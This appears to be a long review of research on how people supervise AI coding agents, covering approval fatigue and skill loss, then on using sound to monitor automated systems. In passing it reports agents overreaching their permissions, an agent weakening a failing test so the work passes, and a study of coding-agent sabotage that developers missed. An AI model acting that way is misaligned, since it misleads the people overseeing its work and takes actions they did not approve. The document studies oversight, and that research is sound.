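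These shortcuts fit the errors in the experiments. Relying on the plan resembles accepting an answer because the process looked reasonable, and relying on passing tests lets silent defects through. The last shortcut is the most worrying because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to judge its work. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

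Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can inspect everything a fast agent does. That seems right, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Several of the developers pointed out that checking an agent's work with tests is only as reliable as the tests. A developer who relied on tests but personally reviewed every change to them would have caught the weakened test in the double-charging example.

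The developers also found it slow to understand code they had not written. One had struggled even to change a font size. This fits Endsley's idea of passive processing. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

An explicit warning does not always break these habits. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

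### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to an agent's permission requests after seeing many of them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of these said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

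More than three quarters of the same people said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If this is true, they are rationing their attention, which is sensible when most requests are harmless. But they were reporting on their own carefulness, and some of them probably exaggerated.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that the users are tired or careless, because an attentive supervisor would approve just as many if 93% of requests were harmless. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make the same point about military staff. Their approval rate would rise if a system became more reliable, but also if approving became a routine. To tell these two causes apart, researchers need to know how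 many bad requests people approve.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

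| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Overreaching requests approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| An AI model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because a participant approved them. All three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

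Fatigue probably doesn't explain these differences, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching requests. The rules may explain part of the gap. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action received no requests for it, so the remaining requests went to more permissive people. Some approvals were also reasonable. Almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

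Approval fatigue is plausible and widely reported, but neither study shows that the same person approves more harmful requests as prompts accumulate. Yan's sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show the effect of months of prompts. Salerno and colleagues' respondents have had months of prompts, but nobody counted their mistakes.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them, or as the paper puts it, "oversight degrades the overseer". It reviews existing research and has no new data. Its argument has four parts, and some have stronger evidence than others.

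*Skills fade.* People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other uses of AI, including an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. This research doesn't show that programmers who use agents lose the ability to find bugs. However, one of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding was "getting rusty".

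*Attention fades.* Repeated approvals make people less attentive. The evidence for this is mainly what users say about themselves.

*Supervisors become less aware of what the agents are doing*, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of experiments, but those experiments were on other kinds of automation, and lower awareness is the least consistent of their findings.

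*Careless approval may train worse agents.* Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next generation of agents harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. They cite research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, which supports one link in the loop, but they have no evidence that the whole loop occurs in agents.

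One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be difficult, but it doesn't show that supervisors get worse, because a job can be hard even when the person's abilities haven't declined.

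It also matters whether people lose attention or skill, because the remedies differ. A developer who approves requests carelessly on a Friday afternoon may be as capable as ever on Monday, but one who can no longer read code well needs practice rather than rest. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and regularly test them on work they do without an agent.

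The closest thing to such a test comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that people who often used agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. This is weak evidence against the argument, because an experiment with only 36 participants could easily have missed a modest decline, and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. The improvement between the two rounds suggests that supervisors can get better when they find out what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' work to see whether people catch them. This would give supervisors that feedback and, over time, show whether their ability to catch errors was declining.

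### The lapses by level

The table sorts the lapses from these studies by the three levels of Endsley's model. The sorting is an interpretation, because nobody tested what the participants perceived, understood or expected at the time.

| Level | Lapse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Never looked | Missing an agent that has stalled or needs an answer | Long and colleagues |
| 1. Never looked | Approving a request by default | Salerno and colleagues |
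| 1. Never looked | Not noticing that the agent had estimated a price | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| 2. Looked but misunderstood | Seeing evidence of a defect without recognising it | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| 2. Looked but misunderstood | Taking passing tests as proof of correct code | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| 2. Looked but misunderstood | Accepting a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
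| 3. Failed to foresee | Opening a whole workspace to an agent for work on one project, and finding that it had changed others | Salerno and colleagues |

Many of the lapses could fit more than one of Endsley's levels. In 34 of the 43 failures in the programming experiment, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. (The number of highly confident failures was also 34, by coincidence.) These look like failures of perception, but if the participants stopped looking because they thought that passing the checks meant the code was correct, the underlying problem was comprehension. Comprehension accounts for either 5 or 39 of the 43 failures, depending on how one classifies these 34. Asking participants what the checks had shown, just before they handed in the code, could have settled the matter.

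In the other four failures, the participants recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it, so these were not lapses of awareness. In Endsley's model, seeing that the agent is on an unofficial website and trusting it anyway is also a decision rather than a lapse of awareness. One participant in the programming experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. People like this may know that they are taking a risk, and telling them more about what the agent is doing would not necessarily change their minds.

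Failures to foresee are rare in the table, probably because the researchers did not ask participants to predict anything. The clearest example comes from one interview, and that person may have misunderstood what the agent was going to do, which would be a failure of comprehension.

The experiments also can't show which level causes the most trouble in ordinary work. They gave people finished work to judge, so nobody could forget to look. Most reports of agents that stalled or waited unnoticed come from interviews with developers who had other work to do. A better experiment would give people a demanding task of their own while several agents ran in the background. It would record when people looked at each agent, what they believed about it and which mistakes they caught.

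## How is automated activity turned into sound?

Computers used to make informative noise by accident. *Real-Time, EDM-Inspired Sonification of the Activity of a Supercomputer* (Alunno and Bientinesi, 2026) describes how mid-twentieth-century programmers tuned AM radios to the interference from a processor and learned to hear what a program was doing. Anyone who wants to hear AI agents has to design the sound, which means deciding what to measure, whether to play a sound for each event or vary a continuous one, and which property of the sound represents the data.

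### What to measure, and when to make a sound

A designer can only represent in sound what software can record. For a coding agent, that includes its tool calls (commands, searches and file edits), the errors they produce, and the time since it last did anything. Software can't record whether the work is right, which is what the supervisor most wants to know.

Some of these data are events, such as a failed test, and others are quantities, such as the number of calls in the last minute. Designers can turn events into a quantity by counting them, or turn a quantity into an event by setting a threshold and registering when the quantity crosses it.

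The simplest design plays one sound per event. In November 2026, Quarkus, a project that makes tools for building web applications in Java, announced an add-on called Quarkus Sonify, describing it as "mostly for fun". It plays a short sound when the application receives a web request and another when it responds. A request to read something makes one tap, a request to submit something makes two rising taps, and a request to delete something makes two falling taps. The response is a clear note if the request succeeded, a hollow note if the page doesn't exist, and a thud if the server failed.

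This works because the developer is usually testing one thing at a time and has just triggered the request herself. Quarkus Sonify runs only during development. On a busy public website, the taps would merge into a rattle.

The alternative to an alarm is a continuous sound that varies with a quantity. Walker and Nees report an argument by Sanderson and colleagues that designers then don't have to choose a threshold, because listeners can hear the value rise and decide for themselves when to worry. Walker and Nees add that more research is needed to show whether this reduces false alarms.

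Some designs fall in between. *Ambisynth* (Berger and Ploennigs, 2024) describes a synthesizer that plays background music in a room and is connected to temperature, humidity and light sensors. The music changes more noticeably as a reading moves outside the comfortable range. Music that a machine composes as it plays also changes at random, and a listener could mistake a random change for a reading, so Berger and Ploennigs reserve some kinds of change for the sensors. WebMelody, which Vickers describes, mixes sounds for a web server's workload into music the user chooses.

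### Pitch, loudness and the alternatives

A designer who uses pitch to convey how many files an agent has changed must decide whether more changes should raise or lower the pitch. Walker and Nees report that listeners expect pitch to rise with temperature but fall with size, and that they perform worse when a display goes against their expectations. For more changed files, listeners might expect a higher note because there is more activity, or a lower one because the change is bigger, so the designer would have to test both.

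She also has to choose a scale. Walker and Nees cite a recommendation to limit musical displays to a range of about 65 notes. If 650 files are spread across that range, each note covers ten files, so an agent that has changed one file sounds the same as an agent that has changed nine.

Pitch was by far the most common choice among the 495 mappings that Dubus and Bresin (2013) collected in *A Systematic Review of Mapping Strategies for the Sonification of Physical Quantities*. That shows what designers like, which may not be what listeners find easiest. Each property has its own strengths:

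| Property | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | A quantity that rises and falls | Few people can judge a note without another to compare it with |
| Loudness | A rough sense of more or less | It also depends on the speaker, the distance and the noise in the room |
| Tempo or density | How often something happens | One busy rate sounds much like another |
| Timbre (the quality that distinguishes a piano from a trumpet) | Telling sources or kinds of event apart | It has no natural order from low to high |
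| Position (left or right) | Keeping sources separate | It needs headphones or well-placed speakers |

### How a sound gets its meaning

An **earcon** is a short musical phrase with an arbitrary meaning. Designers usually build earcons in families. The instrument could identify the agent and the rhythm could identify the event, so that three quick piano notes mean an error in the bug fix and the same notes on a trumpet mean an error in the code review. Earcons can represent anything, but people have to learn them. Brewster, Wright and Edwards found in *An Evaluation of Earcons for Use in Auditory Human-Computer Interfaces* that structured earcons worked better than unstructured bursts of sound, and musical timbres better than simple tones.

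Even well-designed sounds have to be learned. *An Investigation into the Identification of Concurrently Presented Earcons* (McGookin and Brewster, 2003) tested earcons that represented theme-park rides. The instrument indicated the type of ride, the rhythm its intensity, and the register (how high the notes were) its cost. Even after training, participants correctly identified only about 70% of the earcons they heard one at a time. Musical experience probably wouldn't have helped them much, since Walker and Nees report that it has little or no correlation with how well people use such displays.

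An **auditory icon** is a recognisable everyday sound that resembles what it represents, such as breaking glass for a failed test. People need little or no training to understand a good one, but much of what computers do has no everyday sound. Walker and Nees ask what "save" should sound like, and how a listener would tell it from "save as". It is just as hard to think of a natural sound for an agent that has misread its instructions.

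**Parameter mapping** ties a property of a sound to a quantity, such as pitch to the number of changed files. It conveys gradual change better than earcons or auditory icons do, but the listener has to know the rule and can rarely tell an exact value. In an experiment by Smith and Walker, people made much better estimates when they also heard a repeated reference tone that marked the highest value in the data. In a background display, though, a reference tone adds another sound to listen to.

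A **soundscape** can combine all of these to represent several things at once, but each layer makes the others harder to hear.

### Peep: birds, water and crickets

Gilfix and Couch (2000), in *Peep (The Network Auralizer)*, designed a soundscape for administrators who found their networks too important to ignore and too tedious to watch. They used three kinds of sound:

- An event, such as an email, plays a single short sound. Incoming and outgoing emails often occur together, so Gilfix and Couch gave them the calls of two birds that seem to answer each other.
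- A state, such as the load on a machine, controls a continuous sound like a waterfall or wind. The sound ranges from very quiet to "loud and obnoxious".
- A heartbeat is a repeated sound, like a cricket's chirp, which can confirm that a machine is still responding. A mail server that has died can't email anyone a warning, but its cricket stops.

Gilfix and Couch preferred nature sounds to music because birds and frogs sound pleasant in almost any combination, whereas only some musical notes go together. Couch spent many hours outdoors recording with a parabolic microphone, and found wind especially hard to record cleanly.

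Peep's developers first tried to define normal network behaviour so they could correct anything abnormal. They gave up because what counted as normal depended too much on each network's policies and conditions. With Peep, the listener makes that judgement instead, and assumes all is well if the network "sounds like it did yesterday". This works for a network with a daily routine but less well for AI agents, because an agent that spent yesterday searching files may spend today rewriting them.

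Listeners also have to learn what natural sounds mean. Nothing about a birdcall suggests email, although Gilfix and Couch write that network events have easily recognised natural counterparts. Peep's birdcalls are as arbitrary as earcons, though they may be more pleasant to hear. Brosowsky, in *Sonification and augmented cognition*, credits Peep with allowing listeners to detect anomalies, but Gilfix and Couch reported no listening test and said the program had received very little public use.

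### Kebnekaise: a supercomputer as dance music

Alunno and Bientinesi turned the activity of Kebnekaise, a supercomputer at Umeå University in Sweden, into endless electronic dance music. Kebnekaise has 95 nodes, each a powerful computer, in ten groups called partitions. Each partition has one layer of the music, such as the kick drum, the bass or a female voice. The designers rejected a separate sound for every processor core because the information would be lost in a dense mass of sound. The largest partition has 48 nodes but only one layer, so a single idle node in it would probably go unnoticed.

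New data arrive every 15 seconds, a limit the administrator set to avoid using too much of the machine's capacity. The number of running processes determines how many hits each layer plays in a two-bar pattern. Memory use determines how far the pitch climbs between the first hit and the last. Outgoing network traffic adds reverberation, which makes the hits sound as if they come from a larger room.

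The pitch rule is clever because the first hit serves as a reference for the last. But the listener has to pay attention to the whole pattern, which lasts almost four seconds, and to do so separately for each layer. If every node's data were audible, she would hear

95 nodes × 3 measurements × 4 updates a minute = 1,140 values a minute

or 19 a second, which Alunno and Bientinesi considered far too many to tell apart. Each layer therefore moves to the foreground for about 30 seconds while the others fade or stop, and then all ten play together for 30 seconds. The full cycle takes five and a half minutes, so a listener may wait about five minutes to hear a particular partition clearly. She can also select layers on a screen, but then she is no longer just listening in the background.

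Nobody knows the maximum number of processes in advance, so the program scales each value against the highest in a recent period. The published recordings use the last eight updates, or two minutes. Such a short period makes small changes easy to hear, but a partition with a steady, light load soon sounds as busy as one with a steady, heavy load. A longer period would preserve the difference but make the music more monotonous. Alunno and Bientinesi explain this trade-off but don't report tests of what listeners can pick out.

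### How many sounds can a listener follow?

One sound can hide another in two ways. In energetic masking, the sounds share the same frequencies and the louder one drowns out the quieter one in the ear, as a waterfall might drown out soft wind. In informational masking, the ear picks up both sounds but the listener misses one, presumably because of how the brain processes them. Giving each layer of sound its own range of frequencies helps with energetic masking but may not solve informational masking.

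Even when no sound masks another, people can follow only a few sounds at once. The review *Auditory scene analysis in music* describes an experiment in which David Huron played people up to five melodies on similar instruments. They became markedly worse at keeping track beyond three, and Huron concluded that listeners in effect count "one, two, three, many". In *Change deafness for real spatialized environmental scenes*, eight people heard short mixtures of everyday sounds and reported how many sounds each contained. They were right 32% of the time with three sounds, 12% with four and 5% with five.

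Participants in *From sound to source* judged whether a given type of sound was present in a mixture. They did worse as the number of sounds rose from one to five, but still did better than chance with five. A supervisor is therefore more likely to recognise a familiar warning than to keep track of every sound in the mix.

Earcons interfere with each other especially badly because members of a family resemble one another. In McGookin (2004), *Understanding and Improving the Identification of Concurrently Presented Earcons*, people identified 70% of earcons played singly but only 30% when four played together. On average, they identified 0.7 earcons in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so playing four times as many sounds less than doubled the number identified. Using different instruments and starting the earcons at least 300 milliseconds apart helped, but people still missed most of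 them. Playing them from different directions also helped.

Density can also convey only a limited range of activity. In *Human perception of avian biodiversity in naturalistic auditory scenes*, McWalter and Lorenzi (2026) played two-second recordings of bird choruses and asked which of three differed in size from the others. People could tell when at least one chorus was small, but they were guessing when both sizes were 16 birds or more. A soundscape that adds birds as agents get busier would stop being informative when the agents were busiest.

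People are much better at noticing a new sound than a missing one, which is a problem for Peep's crickets. In *Detection of Appearing and Disappearing Objects in Complex Acoustic Scenes* (Cervantes Constantino, Pinggera and colleagues, 2012), listeners heard mixtures of 4 to 14 pulsing tones. They nearly always noticed when a tone was added, however many others were playing. They often missed one that stopped, especially in larger mixtures, and when they did notice, they could rarely tell which tone it was. These listeners were concentrating on clips a few seconds long. A developer absorbed in other work has longer to notice that a cricket has stopped, but is paying far less attention.

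### A mapping for six agents

Suppose a developer runs six agents, and each makes 20 tool calls a minute, for a total of two calls a second. If every call had its own half-second sound and the calls came at random times, about 86% of the sounds would overlap with another. For 45% of the sounds, the next would start within 300 milliseconds, the shortest gap that McGookin tested. Adding a sound for each result, as in Quarkus Sonify, would double the rate to four sounds a second.

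She would still hear most of the individual sounds, because people can distinguish two clicks as little as about five milliseconds apart, according to Brosowsky. But she couldn't work out which agent had done what while also designing a feature. A Geiger counter, which clicks when it detects radiation, has the same limitation. At high rates, people hear how fast it clicks and ignore the individual clicks.

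The design therefore has to combine calls into something simpler. Here is one invented mapping:

| What it represents | Rule | What the developer hears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Count all calls in the last minute and divide by ten | That many raindrops a second, so 12 at the normal rate | Which agents are working and whether their calls make sense |
| Repeated errors | One agent gets the same error three times in five minutes | A woodpecker every 20 seconds until that step succeeds | Which agent it is, and any mistake that produces no error |
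| Waiting for permission | A request goes unanswered for 15 seconds | An owl every 20 seconds until she answers | What the agent wants to do and how risky it is |
| Silence | An unfinished agent that isn't waiting for permission makes no calls for two minutes | A low wind until it makes another call | Whether the agent is stuck or running a slow test |

The developer would probably notice from the rain if most of her agents stopped, but probably not if only one did. Losing one agent lowers the rate from 12 drops a second to 10. But if calls come at random, the total varies by about √120, or 11 calls a minute, even when all six agents are working normally. That changes the rain by about one drop a second, half as much as losing an agent. Counting calls over 15 seconds instead of a minute would make the rain respond sooner, but would double the fluctuation relative to the total.

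A silent agent therefore adds wind to the mix instead of just removing some rain. Complete silence could still mean either that all six agents have finished or that the sound program has crashed.

The three warning sounds are the same for every agent, so the developer has to look at her screen to find out which agent needs her. Giving each agent its own versions would mean learning 18 sounds instead of three. Like ordinary notices, the warnings also depend on thresholds that somebody has to choose. The rain is the only sound that doesn't need thresholds, but it conveys the least information.

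The double-charging example shows how misleading such a mapping can be. The woodpecker starts when the test has failed three times and stops once the agent has weakened the test, while the rain hardly changes. To the developer, it sounds as if the agent has solved its problem. A designer could add a sound for edits to test files, but agents often have good reasons to edit tests, and the designer would have to anticipate this kind of failure.

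## Does continuous sound improve monitoring?

In several laboratory trials, people monitored a process better when they could hear it as well as see it. Sound mostly helped them notice changes. There is less evidence that it helps people understand what has changed, and hardly any that it helps them predict what will happen next.

### A forest for a production line

*Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring* (Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma, 2016) describes the trial closest to the situation of a developer with agents running in the background. Its 18 participants solved arithmetic problems as their main task while looking after a simulated production line. They had to restock the machines with supplies, remove finished output and do maintenance as the machines wore out.

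Each participant worked under three conditions: a visual display of the line alone, the display with auditory alerts, and the display with a continuous forest soundscape driven by events on the line.

Participants monitored the line significantly better with the soundscape than in either other condition, and their arithmetic was not significantly worse. The comparison with alerts is the more useful one because most people who supervise automation already have them.

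As the article's title indicates, the benefit was in how adequate people's interventions were. Timing seems to have been part of it. At one machine, called E, late interventions (after the machine had already stopped) were more common with the display alone or with alerts than with the soundscape. But on several other measures, which Hildebrandt and his co-authors published in *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016), they found no significant difference between the conditions:

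| Measure | Display only | Display and alerts | Display and soundscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical level of the input buffer when people restocked it | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Typical level of the output buffer when people emptied it | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Typical condition of machine C when people maintained it | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Late interventions at machine C | 4 of 65 | 3 of 61 | 1 of 56 |
| Arithmetic problems solved | 131 | 127 | 125 |

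Machine C shows the same pattern as machine E, but it had only five late interventions. If late interventions were equally likely with the display alone and with the soundscape, a split at least this favourable to the soundscape would still occur about one time in four.

The input buffers are a better test of whether people were thinking ahead. Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2014) wrote when they first described the system that the soundscape should attract attention "even before things become critical". If it had done so here, people might have restocked the machines earlier. Instead they let the supplies run slightly lower, although the difference could easily be chance. We can't tell from the buffer levels whether the sound didn't help them look ahead or whether they felt safe waiting because they expected to hear when supplies were short.

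The arithmetic result is also weaker than it sounds. People solved about 5% fewer problems with the soundscape than with the display alone, and 18 participants are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between people's totals in the two conditions, an experiment this small would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 14 problems, or 10%, and would be more likely to miss a smaller one. But people made somewhat smaller errors with the soundscape, so their overall arithmetic scores were slightly better.

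Accounts of the winning condition also differ. The article describes it as the display plus the soundscape, but Hildebrandt's doctoral thesis, *Combining visualization and sonification techniques for monitoring and analyzing business process execution data* (2017), describes it as the display, auditory alerts and continuous sound. If the thesis is right, the experiment shows that adding a soundscape to alerts helps, but not that a soundscape can replace them.

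Participants could see the display in every condition, so the soundscape may have helped mainly by signalling when to look at it. That would be useful, but it is different from knowing the state of the line by ear. Participants also had frequent reasons to listen. On average, each person maintained machine C three or four times per condition, and it was only one of the machines. People who hear nothing important for days might stop paying attention to the sound, but machine problems were too frequent in this experiment to test that.

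### Natural sounds or musical ones?

Another trial suggests that forest sounds may not be the easiest to monitor. *A Perceptual Study of Sound Ecology in Peripheral Sonification* (Poret, Semal and Desainte-Catherine, 2023) compared three soundscapes for a 3D printer that builds metal parts. The printer is noisy and unpleasant to stand beside, so its operators would like to monitor it from elsewhere while they answer email or handle other machines.

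Each soundscape represented the size and temperature of the molten metal and the height and temperature of the part. The natural version used droplets, birdsong, and boiling, crackling or sizzling water. A duck became audible in the birdsong when the part was too high, and a crow when it was too low. The musical version used synthetic notes, and the mixed version used music for the dimensions and water for the temperatures.

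Participants copied sequences of Xs and Os with a mouse and ticked a box whenever they heard something abnormal. The test lasted five minutes, split into ten 30-second rounds. Sixteen people heard the natural version and 15 heard the musical one. Poret and colleagues compared them with 43 people who had heard the mixed version in an earlier experiment.

The researchers scored detection with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which allows for the fact that some people tick boxes more readily than others:

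*d′* = Z(share of real anomalies ticked) − Z(share of false alarms)

Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A listener who catches 84% of the anomalies and gives false alarms 16% of the time scores 1 − (−1), or 2. Someone who ticks every box catches all the anomalies but also has a 100% false alarm rate, and scores 0.

Overall, people detected anomalies best with the mixed soundscape, slightly less well with the musical one and clearly worst with the natural one. But people who heard the natural version seemed to do better at the copying task and found the sound less intrusive. This suggests that a sound that is easy to ignore while working may also be easy to miss when it signals an anomaly. That doesn't apply to every sound, since the height of the part was much easier to monitor through the birds than through the musical drone, perhaps because a duck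 is hard to confuse with other sounds.

These comparisons are rough because participants took the test at home on their own equipment, and the group with the best scores came from a different experiment. The trial also had no silent condition, so it can help a designer choose between soundscapes but can't show that any of them is better than a screen.

Participants also did not have to know what the sounds meant. The boxes were labelled with the names of the sounds, so a person who heard the crow only had to tick the box for birds, without knowing that the crow meant the part was too low. Poret and colleagues deliberately did not test this knowledge. They estimated that a proper test would take several sessions a week for a month or two, ideally with people who operate such printers.

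### A bottling plant with too much to watch

The best-known early trial is ARKola, a simulated cola-bottling plant that William Gaver, Randall Smith and Tim O'Shea described in 1991. Pairs of people ran the plant from separate rooms, talking over an audio and video link. Neither partner could see the whole plant at once because it was too big to fit on one screen. Each machine made a sound suited to its job, such as the clank of bottles, and the rhythm followed the machine's speed. Wasted supplies made a splash or a crash of breaking glass.

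Each pair worked for about an hour with the sounds and about an hour without them. With the sounds, people could keep track of machines that were off their screens, and partners could discuss a problem that only one of them could see. The sounds also blended into an overall plant noise that people could use to judge how things were going.

Gaver and his colleagues based these conclusions mainly on watching the participants, rather than on a statistical test of performance. This is good evidence that people can use such sounds, but weak evidence about how much the sounds help. Running the plant was also the participants' only job, so they could give it their full attention.

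But they also observed that the sound of breaking bottles was so compelling that people sometimes rushed to stop it without finding out why the bottles were breaking, or neglected a more serious problem elsewhere. In Endsley's terms, the sound improved perception but sometimes hindered comprehension.

### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists already use continuous sound to monitor patients. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. In the operating theatre it beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls. This has been common since the 1980s, and it lets an anaesthetist follow heart rate and blood oxygen while looking at something else.

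In a 1999 experiment, Craven and McIndoe found that anaesthetists recognised a fall in oxygen sooner when the oximeter's tone was variable than when it was fixed. In *A Sonification Method for Monitoring Chemical Sensor Data* (2024), Hu, Stockman and colleagues call the oximeter a "moderately successful" use of pitch and note that a small number of people can't hear the change in pitch.

The oximeter has several advantages that a soundscape for a factory or a network usually lacks. Its tone represents only two quantities, and the listener can compare each beep with the last. The listener is a specialist who knows what a fall in oxygen could mean for this patient. These advantages may explain why the tone has lasted so long, but long use doesn't prove that it makes patients safer.

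In the largest trial of pulse oximetry, Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned more than 20,000 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter. Staff detected many more episodes of low oxygen with the device, but the researchers found no significant reduction in complications or deaths. Better detection doesn't guarantee a measurable improvement in outcomes, so it would be hard to prove that the oximeter's tone improves them. The trial also tested the whole device, including its numbers and alarms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tone.

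In 2004, Marcus Watson and Penelope Sanderson tested a sound that also followed each breath the patient took, in and out. Its timing indicated the breathing rate, its loudness the volume of each breath, and its pitch the carbon dioxide breathed out. They ran three experiments with simulated patients. They developed the sound in the first, compared anaesthetists with people who had no medical training in the second, and had anaesthetists monitor a patient while doing another task in the third.

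In the last experiment, the anaesthetists stayed well aware of the patient's state when they used the sound, and they did the other task better than with a visual monitor. This may be the best evidence that continuous sound can give people information as well as alerting them, because the participants were experts in the process they were monitoring, had other work to do, and had to report the patient's condition rather than just notice a change.

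In the second experiment, expertise affected how well people used the sound. Watson and Sanderson also found that some apparent differences between sounds arose because people were more willing to report a change with one sound than with another. A trial that counts only the changes people catch could therefore make a sound look better than it is, because listeners may just be reporting changes more often.

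A simulated patient is much easier to arrange than a real operation. Real operating theatres are noisy, operations can last for hours, and most patients are stable for most of that time.

### Computer networks

People who watch computer networks for attacks have a problem much like that of a developer with several agents. In *Sonification in security operations centres* (2018), Louise Axon and her colleagues asked 21 security practitioners about a prototype that turned network traffic into sound. Participants said they often had to do other work while monitoring. One explained that when they stop to research something suspicious, "you're no longer monitoring". Most saw a use for sound at such times, but some worried that listening would interfere with their main task, or that the task would interfere with listening. Participants gave these opinions after hearing a demonstration, and the researchers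 did not test whether anyone worked better with the sound.

Axon, Happa and colleagues (2019), in *Hearing Attacks in Network Data*, then tested how well people could hear attacks. Their 30 participants were computer science and cybersecurity researchers at Oxford, where the team had built the system. In the recordings, each sampled packet of network data played a note. The instrument indicated the type of traffic, and unfamiliar addresses produced dissonant notes. The recordings contained four kinds of trouble:

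- a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm the network, which sounded like a burst of low, dissonant clarinet notes
- a scan for ways into the network, which produced high, dissonant notes
- a theft of data, which produced piano notes on the right
- a loss of connection, in which the music faded away

Before training, participants heard 30 seconds of normal traffic and then clicked a mouse whenever the music sounded abnormal. They noticed 110 of the 120 problems. After training, they noticed all 120 and correctly named 114. In the other six cases, they mistook a scan for a flood. Musicians and non-musicians did not differ significantly overall, although after training, 24% of non-musicians' clicks were false alarms, compared with 10% of musicians' clicks.

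The loss of connection was the hardest problem to hear. Nine of the 30 people missed it before training, and after training they took an average of 6.4 seconds to notice it, compared with three seconds or less for each other problem. Axon and colleagues think this was because the notes thinned out gradually. The result also fits earlier findings that people are worse at noticing a sound that stops than one that starts.

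In a final test, each participant heard two attacks at once, with no hint that there would be more than one. Sixteen of the 30 identified both, eight identified one and realised there was another, and six did not realise there were two. Five of those six had heard the flood and the scan, the two attacks that people also confused when they heard them separately.

These results are impressive for people who had just learned the system, but the conditions were very favourable. Participants sat with their backs to the screen and had nothing to do except listen. The researchers had generated the traffic and the attacks, and a new attack began soon after the last one ended. Even so, about 15% of clicks after training came when nothing was wrong. On a real network, where serious attacks are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real detections. The researchers also didn't compare sound with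 a screen, so we don't know whether sound was better than the tools people already use.

Sound did not improve performance in another network trial. *Sonification of Network Traffic Flow for Monitoring and Situational Awareness* (Debashi and Vickers, 2017) describes the experiment, in which Mancuso and colleagues had people search recorded traffic for particular packets. Pairs of notes represented each packet's source and destination, and loudness represented its size. Axon and colleagues point out that this task was more like searching a document for a word than listening for a change in a pattern, which hearing is well suited to.

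Debashi and Vickers suggest instead that suspicious traffic should sound different from ordinary traffic, or that only malicious traffic should make a sound. This would make attacks easier to hear, but it requires software that can already recognise them, in which case an ordinary alert might be enough.

Debashi and Vickers's system, SoNSTAR, plays a forest soundscape in which ordinary network traffic might sound like birds and a light breeze, and abnormal traffic like predators or thunder. They tested it on ten students using sound, a visual display or both, and concluded that sound gave people better understanding and performance with less workload than visual methods. That is a strong conclusion for such a small sample. They also say that operators must know well how networks behave to make sense of the sounds. In Endsley's terms, much of the understanding would come from the listener's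 mental model, and people without one might learn from the thunder only that something is wrong.

### Experts and an hourly bulletin

In *The design of Datascapes*, Lenzi, Terenghi and colleagues (2024) tested sound with eight experts in network management and cybersecurity, using two kinds of network. In both, an algorithm searched the data for anomalies and the sound conveyed its results. The designers wanted listeners to be able to tell that an attack was under way, how serious it was and which part of the network it affected.

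In the first trial, six experts monitored a simulated town's water supply. Each of the town's five districts had its own sound, which lasted longer or repeated more often as the algorithm found more signs of trouble there. Every hour for eight hours, the experts heard a bulletin of up to ten seconds, repeated a few times in case they had been distracted, and then filled in a questionnaire. They tested four versions over two weeks and tended to do better with everyday, untuned sounds than with musical ones.

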